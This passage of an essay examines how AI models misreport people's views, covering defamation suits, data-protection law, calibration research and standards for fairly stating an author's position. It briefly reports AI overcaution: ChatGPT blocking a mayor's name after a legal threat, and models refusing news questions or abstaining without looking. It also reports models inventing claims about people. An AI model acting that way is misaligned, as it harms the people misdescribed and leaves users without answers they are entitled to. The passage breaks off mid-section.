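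The AI had also allegedly admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes it as a new way to try to prove actual malice. The Volokh Conspiracy had already dismissed such admissions as red herrings, and that seems right. Starbuck's whole case is that the AI invents things about him, and a model has no obvious access to information about how many users saw an answer or what its makers intended. The letters to the legal department are better evidence, although the court has not seen their contents. Starbuck must still show that the people who received them were responsible for what the AI told users.

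The third case concerns James Keene, an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia. He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin, in a federal court in Illinois, let part of the claim go ahead in September 2026, but it does not confirm what he dismissed. The court is treating Keene as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice.

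Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He says Google apologised to him privately in 2025 for an unexplained error, yet its Overviews kept making false statements until late September 2026. One from June 2026 again said he was serving a life sentence. Two from September were less extreme, with one calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and the other describing a 1996 sentence for marijuana and weapons offences. Keene did go to prison for drug dealing, but he denies being a kingpin or ever having a weapons charge. Google could argue that the September statements are true in substance, but it could hardly argue that about the life sentence. As of mid-October, Google had not responded to the new complaint.

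Other suits have not got as far. One, against Microsoft, concerned an AI answer that merged the biographies of two men with similar names, one of them a convicted terrorist. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public ruling, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.

### Whether developers should be liable

Section 230, a 1996 US law, usually shields websites from liability for what their users post, because it says a website does not count as the speaker of information that someone else provides. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) contrasts AI Overviews with social media platforms, which pass on other people's posts. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect statements that an AI generates itself. An assistant that only displayed the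 economist's three essays would be passing on her words, but the assistant itself wrote the sentence "she opposes the charge," which appears in none of them.

The main argument for liability is that a false account of someone's views is a new false statement, and if the company is not responsible for it, nobody is. A newspaper that summarises a court ruling is responsible for its summary. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* argues that AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as *The New York Times*. That protection is strong, but it does not cover falsehoods that a newspaper publishes with actual malice.

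Companies reply that users know not to believe everything a chatbot tells them. In January 2026, Google argued in a federal court in Illinois that its AI Overviews could not defame anyone because their disclaimers kept ordinary users from taking them as fact, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026). The case appears to be Keene's, in which the judge found that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers without knowing their wording and who had seen them.

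A general notice that AI can make mistakes is also a weak defence in principle, because it doesn't help readers tell which sentences are false. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running collection of Volokh's posts, includes his argument that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know the risk of error is considerable. It also quotes a warning that invented statements may become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users come to trust the models. A company that advertises its assistant as a research tool can't easily claim that nobody relies on it.

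The disclaimer in Walters's case worked because it came with warnings about the specific request. An assistant can do the same for the economist by stating that it has read three essays and doesn't know how the user chose them. This protects both her and the company better than a general disclaimer would, because the user learns what is wrong with the evidence.

The main argument against liability is that companies would avoid it by blocking true statements along with false ones. In 2023, the Australian mayor Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT said he had been convicted in a bribery scheme that he had in fact helped to expose. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to produce certain names, including his. The block presumably prevented the false claim, but it also kept ChatGPT from telling anyone that he had helped to expose the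 scheme.

If that became the normal response to a legal threat, the people best able to hire lawyers would disappear from assistants' answers. They include politicians and business leaders, whose views the public most needs to compare. The cost of a lawsuit could have this effect even if the company expected to win, and Volokh and Bambauer discuss a possible wave of expensive cases, helped by Delaware's lenient rules at the early stages. In a review quoted in Volokh's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Goldberg, an expert on tort law, agrees that AI companies are more exposed than traditional platforms, but considers the prospects for liability in some ways less grim than Volokh does.

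A duty to act on specific notices seems the best compromise, and it would suit misreported stances rather well. If the economist sends a link to the essay in which she says she would keep the charge, an employee can check it in a few minutes. A politician who wants an assistant to stop mentioning an embarrassing speech can't provide comparable evidence. The company would still need a technical remedy, because a model does not store its answers in one place as a newspaper stores an article, and it may repeat the falsehood in new words. Giving the model the economist's statement whenever someone asks about her would be more useful than blocking her name.

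### Outside the United States

A court in Munich has gone further than any US court. In 2026, it issued a temporary injunction against Google, whose AI Overviews had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results*, the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that users could check the links, partly because the linked pages did not support the claims. The court also held that AI-generated statements lack the free speech protection that people's opinions have, Security Management reports. UTS (2026), an Australian university, describes the ruling as preliminary, and Google has announced an appeal.

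German law also protects people directly against false attribution. In 1980, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the novelist Heinrich Böll, whom a television commentator had misquoted while accusing him of encouraging terrorism. The court held that free speech does not cover incorrect quotations. It added that when someone's words allow more than one reading, a critic must make clear that his own is an interpretation. That rule is very close to the economist's complaint about the assistant.

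Britain has a narrower right, under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, to object to being falsely named as the author of a work. The politician Alan Clark used it in 1998 against the London *Evening Standard*, which had published spoof diaries under his name. An assistant might infringe this right if it generated a whole essay and presented it as the economist's, but not if it only misdescribed her views.

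The European Union's data protection law can apply to a false statement about someone even if it does not damage their reputation. The law obliges organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and it gives people a right to have errors corrected. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person, so a sentence about where the economist stands probably qualifies. The privacy group noyb relied on the accuracy rule in March 2025, when it complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had described a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, as having murdered two of his children. It is less clear what accuracy requires when an assistant draws an inference from three essays and labels it as an inference. Errors are also difficult to correct when they lie in a model's training and not in a record that someone can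 edit.

### Harm without defamation

In many US states, people can sue over a false portrayal even if it doesn't disgrace them, under a privacy claim called *false light*. The claim covers publicity that presents someone to the public as something they are not. But the portrayal must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and it normally has to reach the public at large. A mistaken answer about someone's views on road pricing, given to one user at a time, meets neither requirement.

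The false account can still harm the economist considerably. The council might leave her off the panel reviewing the charge because an official's assistant listed her as an opponent. Campaigners against the charge might invite her to speak, then accuse her of changing sides when she defends it. Supporters of the charge may stop reading her, and opponents may cite her work for a conclusion she rejects. None of these people thinks she is dishonest or incompetent, because they see the view they wrongly attribute to her as a reasonable one.

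She would also have trouble finding out. When a newspaper misreports her position, she or a colleague will probably see the article, and she can write to the editor. But an assistant's answer appears on one person's screen, and the official who leaves her off the panel has no reason to tell her about it.

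## How sure an assistant should be, and how to say so

An official who reads "she opposes the charge" can't tell whether the economist said so herself or the assistant guessed it from three essays. The assistant should word the two cases differently, because the claim is much more likely to be true if she said it.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. When a well-calibrated assistant calls authors "70% likely" to be opponents, about 70% of them are. One answer is not enough to check this, because if the assistant calls the economist a likely opponent and she turns out to be a supporter, the estimate may still have been reasonable. But if the assistant is wrong about half of the authors it was almost certain of, it is overconfident.

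### The passage and its author

An assistant can be nearly certain that an essay is critical but not at all certain that its author is a critic. *B-CARE* (2026), which looks for errors in stance labels, includes a prompt for the first kind of confidence, in which a model rates from 0 to 3 how strongly a text supports a proposed label. Each of the three pasted essays might get a 3 for "against", at least if the target is the price.

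Those ratings are about three texts, so averaging them doesn't give the probability that the economist opposes the charge. In the earlier example, that probability was 60% when there was an even chance that someone had picked the essays because they were critical. An assistant that uses its confidence about the essays as its confidence about the author will be overconfident even if it reads every essay correctly.

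A common way to score probabilities is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the author is an opponent and 0 if not, and lower scores are better. Suppose an assistant describes 100 authors based on critical excerpts, and 60 of them are opponents. The table shows the assistant's score if it gives all 100 the same probability of being an opponent.

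| Stated probability of "opponent" | Squared gap for each of the 60 opponents | Squared gap for each of the 40 others | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.3625 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For "95%", the sum is (60 × 0.0025 + 40 × 0.9025) ÷ 100. Both "95%" and "60%" mean that each author is more likely to be an opponent, so their scores differ only because of the confidence stated. Answering "95%" scores even worse than answering "50%" for everyone, which requires no knowledge.

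The assistant that says "60%" is perfectly calibrated, but its answer doesn't help tell the opponents from the supporters. Suppose it searches for more of each author's work. It then rates 60 authors as 90% likely to be opponents, and 54 of them are. It rates the other 40 authors as 15% likely, and 6 of them are. It is still calibrated, and its score falls to 0.105.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, make the same distinction for a single question that a model sees with different amounts of evidence. They prove that the squared error is made up of the error in the model's average confidence on the question and the model's failure to raise or lower that confidence as the evidence changes. A model that was equally sure about the economist after three essays and after fifty could have the right average confidence and still fail to adjust it to the evidence.

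They also had a model answer several times from each set of evidence and counted how often it was right. They then trained the model so that its probability of choosing to answer, rather than ask for more information, matched that rate. On hospital diagnoses, this improved the Brier score of the model Kimi K2.6 from 0.219 to 0.105, although rescaling its original confidence alone improved the score to 0.124. Because the researchers varied the evidence without trying to mislead the model, a model trained this way could still be too sure about an author when a user had picked the essays.

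### How well models judge their own answers

Most research on model confidence uses questions about facts or reasoning. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, is closer to the economist's case because the models had to infer a fact about the author from a text. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. Six models tried to match each answer to its writer's age and gender and stated their confidence. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

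| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The bottom three did about as well as guessing, yet their average confidence was 73% to 88%. Claude Fable 5 was less confident than it should have been. GPT-5.6 Sol looks well calibrated, but across four versions of the task it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so its stated confidence didn't help identify which answers were right. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

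The 17-year-old had written in a formal, cautious style, which led the weaker models to guess that the writer was older. When Lee added a sentence saying that people adapt their style to their audience, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, but the three weakest models did not improve. A similar sentence saying that supporters of a policy also criticise it might help with stance, though nobody seems to have tested this. The study used only three texts on one topic, chosen because the youngest writer sounded old, and had no human comparison. Lee included GPT-4o, from 2024, to show change over time. The results show that recent models' confidence can be badly mismatched with their accuracy, but not how often this happens.

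Older studies found more uniform overconfidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, on newly generated reasoning questions. The models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. People who answered a sample of the same questions were right 66% of the time and estimated 70%.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that the confidence of three models from 2024 changed too little as questions got harder. On high school biology, GPT-4o was right 95% of the time, and its confidence was off by about 3 percentage points. On expert-level physics, it was right 43% of the time, and its confidence was off by 43 points. That gap fell to 21 points when the researchers asked the model, before it answered any questions, to estimate how many it could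 answer. An assistant could likewise judge whether the essays settle the economist's stance before it drafts an answer, because a fluent draft may make the conclusion seem better supported than it is.

News assistants rarely refused to answer questions in 2025. In the EBU study, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier test. The earlier rate was mostly due to Gemini, which accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals. An assistant can also abstain without refusing, by responding that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

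The journalists also thought that many answers sounded more certain than their sources justified, although the study did not measure how many. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had given an explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know". In another case, two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, but Gemini's answer to the Finnish broadcaster Yle was that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space. The answer suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film.

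The EBU cites research by OpenAI, which argues that models guess because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) reports that nine of ten widely used tests give no credit for "I don't know".

Some newer tests do not penalise a model for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall, rewarding correct answers, penalising wrong ones and scoring refusals as zero. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, at 68%. Of the questions Gemini 4 Argon did not answer correctly, it answered only 4% wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest. So a current model can hold back when it doesn't know a fact, but the test doesn't show whether it would also hold back about an author's overall stance when given three persuasive essays.

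### Noticing that the evidence falls short

Models seem more likely to answer from partial evidence than from none. *CLADE* (2026) tested small models with two kinds of page, one with no information about the answer and one that covered only the broader category the answer belonged to. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions with the first kind but only 55.3% with the second. Across three small models, between 46% and 59% of the answers given from the broader pages were correct, compared with 84% to 95% when the page named the answer. The economist's three essays resemble the broader pages because they cover the right subject but do not answer the question.

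A simple instruction can prevent much of this guessing. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. After Mohammadi told them to answer only from the material and point out any gaps, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

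Most of the remaining faults were cases where a model overstated the material. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". A stricter judge model found unsupported additions in 17% to 19% of the parts the material did cover. This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person. It suggests the instruction might stop an assistant from inventing the economist's views on charging by the mile, but not from turning criticism of the price into criticism of the charge.

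Instructions to abstain are less reliable when the material itself is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested passages in which the correct answer had been replaced with a plausible wrong one, and found that telling small models to abstain did not solve the problem. A misleading selection of an author's essays may be even harder to detect, because the author wrote every word.

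Telling the model how the essays were chosen may not be enough either. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, showed 13 models two sources that disagreed, along with a record of how often each had been right before. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, yet its choices did not change when the researchers swapped the two records. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. An explicit rule for weighing the evidence increased the records' influence on two other Qwen models' choices by 39 and 47 percentage points. A user who knows that the essays came from a search for criticism should therefore say so and ask the assistant not to infer the economist's overall stance from them.

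### Four answers to the same question

Suppose the three essays deal only with the price and the exemptions. The assistant could answer the user in any of these ways.

| Kind of answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Overclaim | "She opposes the congestion charge." |
| Empty hedge | "She appears to oppose the congestion charge, though her views may be more complex and I could be wrong." |
| Abstention | "I can't tell from these essays whether she supports or opposes the charge." |
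| Specific answer | "In these three essays, she argues that the price is too high and the exemptions are badly drawn. She doesn't say whether the city should keep the charge, so she could be a supporter who wants it improved or an opponent. A passage where she says whether she would keep it would settle the question. Do you know how these three essays were chosen?" |

The overclaim is false because the economist is a supporter. If the assistant gave the same unqualified answer about all 100 authors in the Brier example, readers would reasonably take it as 100% confidence, and the score would be 0.40.

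An empty hedge leaves the overclaim in place. "Her views may be more complex" is true of every author, so it gives the user no reason to doubt this claim in particular. Mohammadi counted a hedged claim as a claim, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" did not count as admitting a gap. Under that rule, adding an empty hedge to an overclaim does not improve it.

The abstention is accurate, and if we treat it as "50%", it scores 0.25, almost as good as the 0.24 for the best single estimate. The gap would be wider if the evidence were stronger. If 90 of the 100 authors were opponents, saying "90%" would get a better score of 0.09, while abstaining would still score 0.25.

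Whether to name a stance also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a correct answer gains one point, a wrong one loses *k* points and abstaining scores zero, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). When right and wrong answers count equally, as they do for Artificial Analysis, the threshold is 50%, so an assistant that is 60% sure should guess. If calling a supporter an opponent is four times as bad as a correct answer is good, the threshold is 80%. Much of the harm from a mistake about the economist falls on her, and she has no say in whether the assistant guesses, which is a reason to set *k* well above 1.

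The specific answer leaves open the same question as the plain abstention, but it also includes what she argues and what the user should look for. It leaves out the 60% because that figure depends on a guess about how the user found the essays, and printing it would make the guess look like a measurement. If one of the essays contained a clue, such as the request about night-shift workers, the answer should include that too.

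### Searching, and knowing the author already

An assistant that can search should do so before it gives any of these answers. Some current models abstain too early. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about satellite images and let them answer "insufficient evidence". Most of the models gave that answer when the evidence was insufficient, but GPT-6 Astra also gave it in 38.8% of its runs on a set of questions that it could have answered. It usually stopped after a few steps without opening an image. On the questions in this set that needed a map, it was right in 98% of the runs in which it answered.

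If the search finds the economist's statement that on balance she would keep the charge, the assistant no longer needs to abstain. It can answer, "She supports the charge and wrote in May that she would keep it, but she thinks the price is too high and the exemptions are badly designed." This is shorter and more useful than the specific answer in the table. If the search finds only more complaints about the price, the specific answer is still best, with a note of where the assistant looked.

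*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) points out that finding evidence is different from having enough of it. In one fact-checking contest it cites, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with missing or conflicting evidence.

An assistant's answer should not depend on how firmly anyone has already stated a conclusion, though in practice it may. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier answer in the conversation made the model Gemma abstain less often, by 31.9 percentage points in one comparison. When a user insisted on a claim, the model gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often, perhaps because the user had asked it to confirm something it could not. An assistant that has already called the economist an opponent may need to set that answer aside when it reads new evidence.

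When the assistant can't search and knows nothing else about the economist, the specific answer is the best of the four. If the user wants one line, the assistant can give the plain abstention, ideally with the reason, for example "These essays are only about the price, so I can't tell from them whether she supports the charge."

An assistant that already knows the author has evidence beyond the essays it is given. Li and colleagues consider evidence sufficient if it lets the model answer correctly, and they include what the model learned in training, so the same three essays may be enough for one model but not another. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models are often right without sufficient evidence because they answer from memory. If the economist is well known as a supporter, an assistant that ignored this would leave out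 its most useful information.

But a familiar name can make a model too confident. Naru News describes research by Anthropic on a signal inside a model that meant "I don't know". The signal was on by default, and a familiar name turned it off. Sometimes this happened when the model did not know the answer, and it then made one up. An assistant might likewise recognise the economist's name from a few news stories and invent a position for her.

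The assistant should say what comes from memory and that it may be out of date. It could answer, "I remember her as a supporter of the charge, but I can't check whether that is still true. These three essays criticise its price and exemptions, but a supporter could do that too." If it can search, it should use that memory to decide what to look for and base its answer on what it finds.

### Whether caveats help

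A specific limit can be part of a correct answer. When Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tested chatbots on questions about British public life, several presented rules that held in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A caveat about Scotland would have made those answers right for people who live there. Users who ask a simple question and get a list of reservations can still fairly complain about empty hedges, and about assistants that refuse whenever there is any doubt. The BBC/EBU toolkit lists refusing legitimate news questions as a fault, along with an overconfident tone.

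An assistant can also be careful without saying less. In Mohammadi's pilot, the instruction to stay within the material did not make Claude Haiku 4.5 withhold anything the material covered, while the smaller Llama model withheld 7% of it. The specific answer about the economist gives the user more information than the overclaim does, because it includes her actual complaints. A good caveat gives the user something to act on. Unlike "I could be wrong," the caveat "she doesn't say whether the city should keep the charge" identifies a question the user can look into.

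A more serious worry is that readers ignore caveats. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links, so few will check a doubtful claim. The EBU report cites a BBC survey in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise accurately.

Sun and colleagues tested how people respond to a model's stated confidence. Participants answered reasoning questions, then saw a model's answer and could revise their own. Some also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the model's answer made participants 5.6 to 7 percentage points more accurate. But their overconfidence, which had been about 4 points, rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the confidence. Even the model's least confident answers, at 80% to 90%, made people surer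 without making them more accurate.

This is good evidence against showing users a percentage from an overconfident model. It is weaker evidence against caveats in words, because no participant saw a warning that the evidence was too thin to answer the question. The percentages were also too high, which added to the overconfidence of participants who trusted them.

If readers do skip caveats, they will remember a false claim and not the warning that follows it. The assistant should therefore put the limit in the claim itself, not in a closing sentence. The specific answer begins, "In these three essays, she argues that the price is too high and the exemptions are badly drawn." A user who copies only that line into an email will still be sending something true.

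## What counts as a fair account of someone's position

The economist could call even the careful sentence "In these three essays, she argues that the price is too high" unfair, because it mentions none of the 40 essays in which she supports the charge. Whether she is right depends on which of four plausible standards we apply: fidelity to the words shown, proportion across the body of work, recognisability (whether the author would accept the account) or equal treatment of people on different sides.

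### Fidelity to the words shown

A faithful account gives the meaning of a passage without adding to it. An assistant can always aim for this because it needs only the passage, and the user can check the account against it.

Philosophers have a rule for interpreting ambiguous words, called the *principle of charity*. Neil Wilson named it in *Substances without Substrata* (1959). He imagined a man, Charles, making five claims about "Caesar", among them that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and married Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to pick the person who makes the most of these claims true, so Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage. W. V. Quine applied a similar rule to translation in *Word and Object* (1960), arguing that a bad translation is more likely than a very silly speaker. Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that we can't understand other people unless we count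 them right on most matters. That goes further than Bevir's presumption of coherence, since it requires us to assume that people's beliefs are mostly true as well as consistent.

Strict charity can credit an author with truer beliefs than the author holds. In a 1973 paper, Richard Grandy imagined a party guest who says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". The man the guest can see is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher, but a philosopher out in the garden is drinking a real martini. Charity would take the guest to mean the man in the garden, because that makes the sentence true. Grandy preferred to credit speakers with the beliefs someone in their position would plausibly have, mistakes included, and called this the *principle of humanity*.

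Grandy's rule suits an assistant better. Suppose the economist writes that the charge has cut bus use, and the assistant knows that bus use rose. It should report her claim and, if it matters to the user, add that bus use rose. If it kept looking for a reading on which she was right, it would end up attributing its own view to her.

A faithful summary can still be cherry-picked. Someone could summarise all ten of an author's critical essays perfectly and leave out her other forty. That summary is fair as an account of what she argues in those ten essays, but not if readers will take it as an account of her overall stance.

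### Proportion across the body of work

The best-known rule on proportion is in Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which requires editors to represent all significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. According to the policy, editors can give a view too much weight through the length of a passage, its placement or what appears next to it, even if every sentence is true. The policy also includes a test that Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales proposed in 2003. An editor should easily be able to find a view held by most people in a field in standard reference works, and to name prominent supporters of a view held by a significant minority.

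Wikipedia's policy is meant for disagreements between people, but it also works when one person's writings express mixed views. The economist's criticisms take up a fifth of her essays, so devoting half of an account to them would give them too much weight.

But a summary that gives each topic space in proportion to its page count can miss what matters. In the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin wrote almost nothing about human evolution beyond the sentence "Light will be thrown on the origin of man and his history". A proportional summary would leave out the implication that most alarmed his readers. Similarly, one sentence in which the economist said she would scrap the charge could matter more than forty essays on how well it cuts traffic.

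Wikipedia partly avoids this problem because it measures prominence in published sources, and Darwin's reviewers wrote a great deal about humans. If an economist has few reviewers, the assistant has to weigh her passages itself, by whether they are about the charge as a whole, how explicit they are and how recently she wrote them. That takes judgement, but the assistant can explain its reasons, which a page count would hide. It can't apply the standard if it has seen only three essays and knows nothing about the rest of her work.

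### Recognisability

In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out four steps for criticising someone. The critic restates the target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists any points of agreement, mentions anything learned from the target, and only then criticises. Dennett called these steps *Rapoport's rules* after the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who had advised debaters in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) to show that they understood their opponents and to work out the conditions under which an opponent's claim holds.

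One reason to ask the author is that she knows which points matter most to her. She can also catch errors that a quotation check misses, as Lisa Feldman Barrett did when a book credited her with a view of emotions that she rejects. Even without asking the author, it is useful to look for the conditions under which a claim holds. For example, the economist's complaint about night-shift workers concerns one group in one winter, and she is much more likely to accept an account that includes those limits.

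An assistant's report of an economist's position is good enough if she would say, "Yes, that's what I think." Dennett's first step is to restate a position so well that the person who holds it wishes she had put it that way. That is the wrong target for a report, because the assistant may have given her a better argument than the one she made.

An assistant usually can't ask an author whether its account of her position is fair, so it might consider whether people who share her view would accept the account. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a similar test on his blog in 2011, after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals understand conservatives better than conservatives understand liberals. In Caplan's *ideological Turing test*, he would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would face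 the same test among libertarians.

The test exposes caricature well, but it measures understanding of a group. A model that could pass as a typical supporter of congestion charges might still attribute to the economist the typical supporter's view of the price, which she rejects.

A more serious problem is that authors could use recognisability to hide the unflattering parts of their records. Politicians rarely accept an account that includes their broken promises. Even a sincere author is not the authority on everything. In 2012, the novelist Philip Roth objected to a Wikipedia article that linked the hero of *The Human Stain* to the writer Anatole Broyard. Roth said he had based the story on something that happened to his friend Melvin Tumin, a sociologist. By his account, a Wikipedia administrator agreed that an author is the greatest authority on his own work, but said that the site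 needed secondary sources. Roth then published an open letter in *The New Yorker*, which Wikipedia's editors could cite.

The administrator's position was partly reasonable, though the exchange made Wikipedia look absurd. Roth knew better than anyone what had inspired him, but he had no special authority over what critics had written about the book, and an article can report both his account and theirs.

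Wikipedia's policy on living people requires editors to immediately remove contentious claims that lack a good source. But if an incident in a public figure's life is relevant and well documented, it belongs in the article even if the subject dislikes it, and so does any denial. Similarly, an assistant could recheck its account when an author objects, and often report the objection, without giving the author a veto.

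### Equal treatment

An assistant treats people equally if it draws the same conclusion from the same kind of evidence whichever side they are on. If three critical essays by a supporter lead it to answer "I can't tell", three supportive essays by an opponent should too. This standard compares both sides because a slant can be invisible in any single answer. Each claim Grok added to posts about abortion might have been defensible, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found the slant when they compared the two sides.

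Critics object that equal treatment leads to false balance. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff documented a case in *Balance as Bias* (2004), a study of 636 articles on global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it, although scientists overwhelmingly held the first view. An assistant would make the same mistake if it found one contradiction in one politician's record and twenty in another's, then described both politicians as "sometimes inconsistent".

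A fair account applies the same rules to everyone, even if the results are unequal. If an assistant reports every documented contradiction for two politicians, and one has many more than the other, that politician's account will be much harsher, and fairly so. The assistant should choose the rule before it knows whom the rule will favour, because a rule chosen afterwards can apply to both sides and still single one out.

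### When the standards conflict

Suppose a councillor has praised the congestion charge in 20 speeches but voted four times against extending it. A faithful summary of the speeches would describe the councillor as a supporter, and the councillor would gladly accept that description. Comparing the number of speeches and votes doesn't settle the councillor's overall position, because nobody can say how many speeches equal a vote.

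Votes are usually better evidence than speeches of what a politician will do, because they have greater consequences for the politician. But each vote is on a specific proposal. In October 2003, the US senator John Kerry voted for an amendment that would have paid for $87 billion of spending, mostly on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, by reducing tax cuts for high earners. The amendment failed, and he voted against the final bill. He later explained, "I actually did vote for the $87 billion before I voted against it." His opponents used the line as proof that he had no fixed position, but his votes didn't contradict each other because they were on different ways of paying for the spending.

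The assistant should therefore report what the councillor said, how they voted and what each vote was on. If the user wants to know how the councillor will vote next, the votes should come first. If the statements and votes still conflict, the assistant should report the conflict and not try to resolve it by declaring one or the other sincere.

When an author disowns early work, an account the author would recognise can conflict with one that gives each work its due weight. W. H. Auden came to reject several of his best-known political poems, including "September 1, 1939". When Robin Skelton wanted five of them for the anthology *Poetry of the Thirties* (1964), Auden agreed on condition that Skelton tell readers he considered them "trash which he is ashamed to have written". An assistant should likewise present disowned work together with the author's disavowal.

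The assistant should also distinguish an author's change of mind from a denial that she ever held the view. If the economist says "I no longer believe what I wrote in 2019", she is the best authority on that, and the assistant should change its account of her present stance. If she says "I never opposed the charge" but called for its abolition in a 2019 essay, the assistant should report both her denial and the essay.

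### A user who wants the case for hypocrisy

Suppose the user now asks for the strongest case that the economist is a hypocrite. Suppose also that she wrote in March that the charge is fair to every driver, and in May she asked the council to exempt her own street.

An assistant can help a user make the case that a public figure has contradicted themselves. People have good reason to hold public figures to what they have said, and readers don't expect a case for one side to be a neutral biography. The assistant may collect real contradictions, quote and date them, and explain why they would matter to a critic. To treat both sides equally, it should do the same for a user who wants the case against someone on the other side.

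A fair account should accuse someone of hypocrisy only if they evade a standard they apply to others. Changing one's mind is not hypocrisy, and neither is supporting a policy while disliking its downsides. The accusation sometimes also requires a claim about motive that the texts can't support.

| The assistant may write | It must not write |
|---|---|
| "In March she called the charge fair to every driver. In May she asked the council to exempt her own street." | "She has never believed that the charge is fair." |
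| "A critic could argue that she wants other drivers to bear a cost that she avoids." | "Her support for the charge is a pose." |
| "This is the strongest case against her, and it rests on two of her 50 essays." | "Her work as a whole shows that she is a hypocrite." |

A one-sided case doesn't have to praise its target, so the assistant may leave out her good work on bus lanes, but it can't leave out a fact that defeats the accusation. If she asked for an exemption for every street beside the hospital, and hers is one of them, a case that mentions only her street is false, not just partial. An assistant that finds such a fact should tell the user the case is weak.

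The user might delete the label and post the rest as a fair summary. The assistant can't prevent that, but it can put the label in the opening sentence and avoid any line that would be false when quoted alone. Wikipedia is stricter and bars editors from combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. That rule makes sense for a neutral summary, but it would rule out most arguments, including honest ones.

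### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these as being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency and acting with care.

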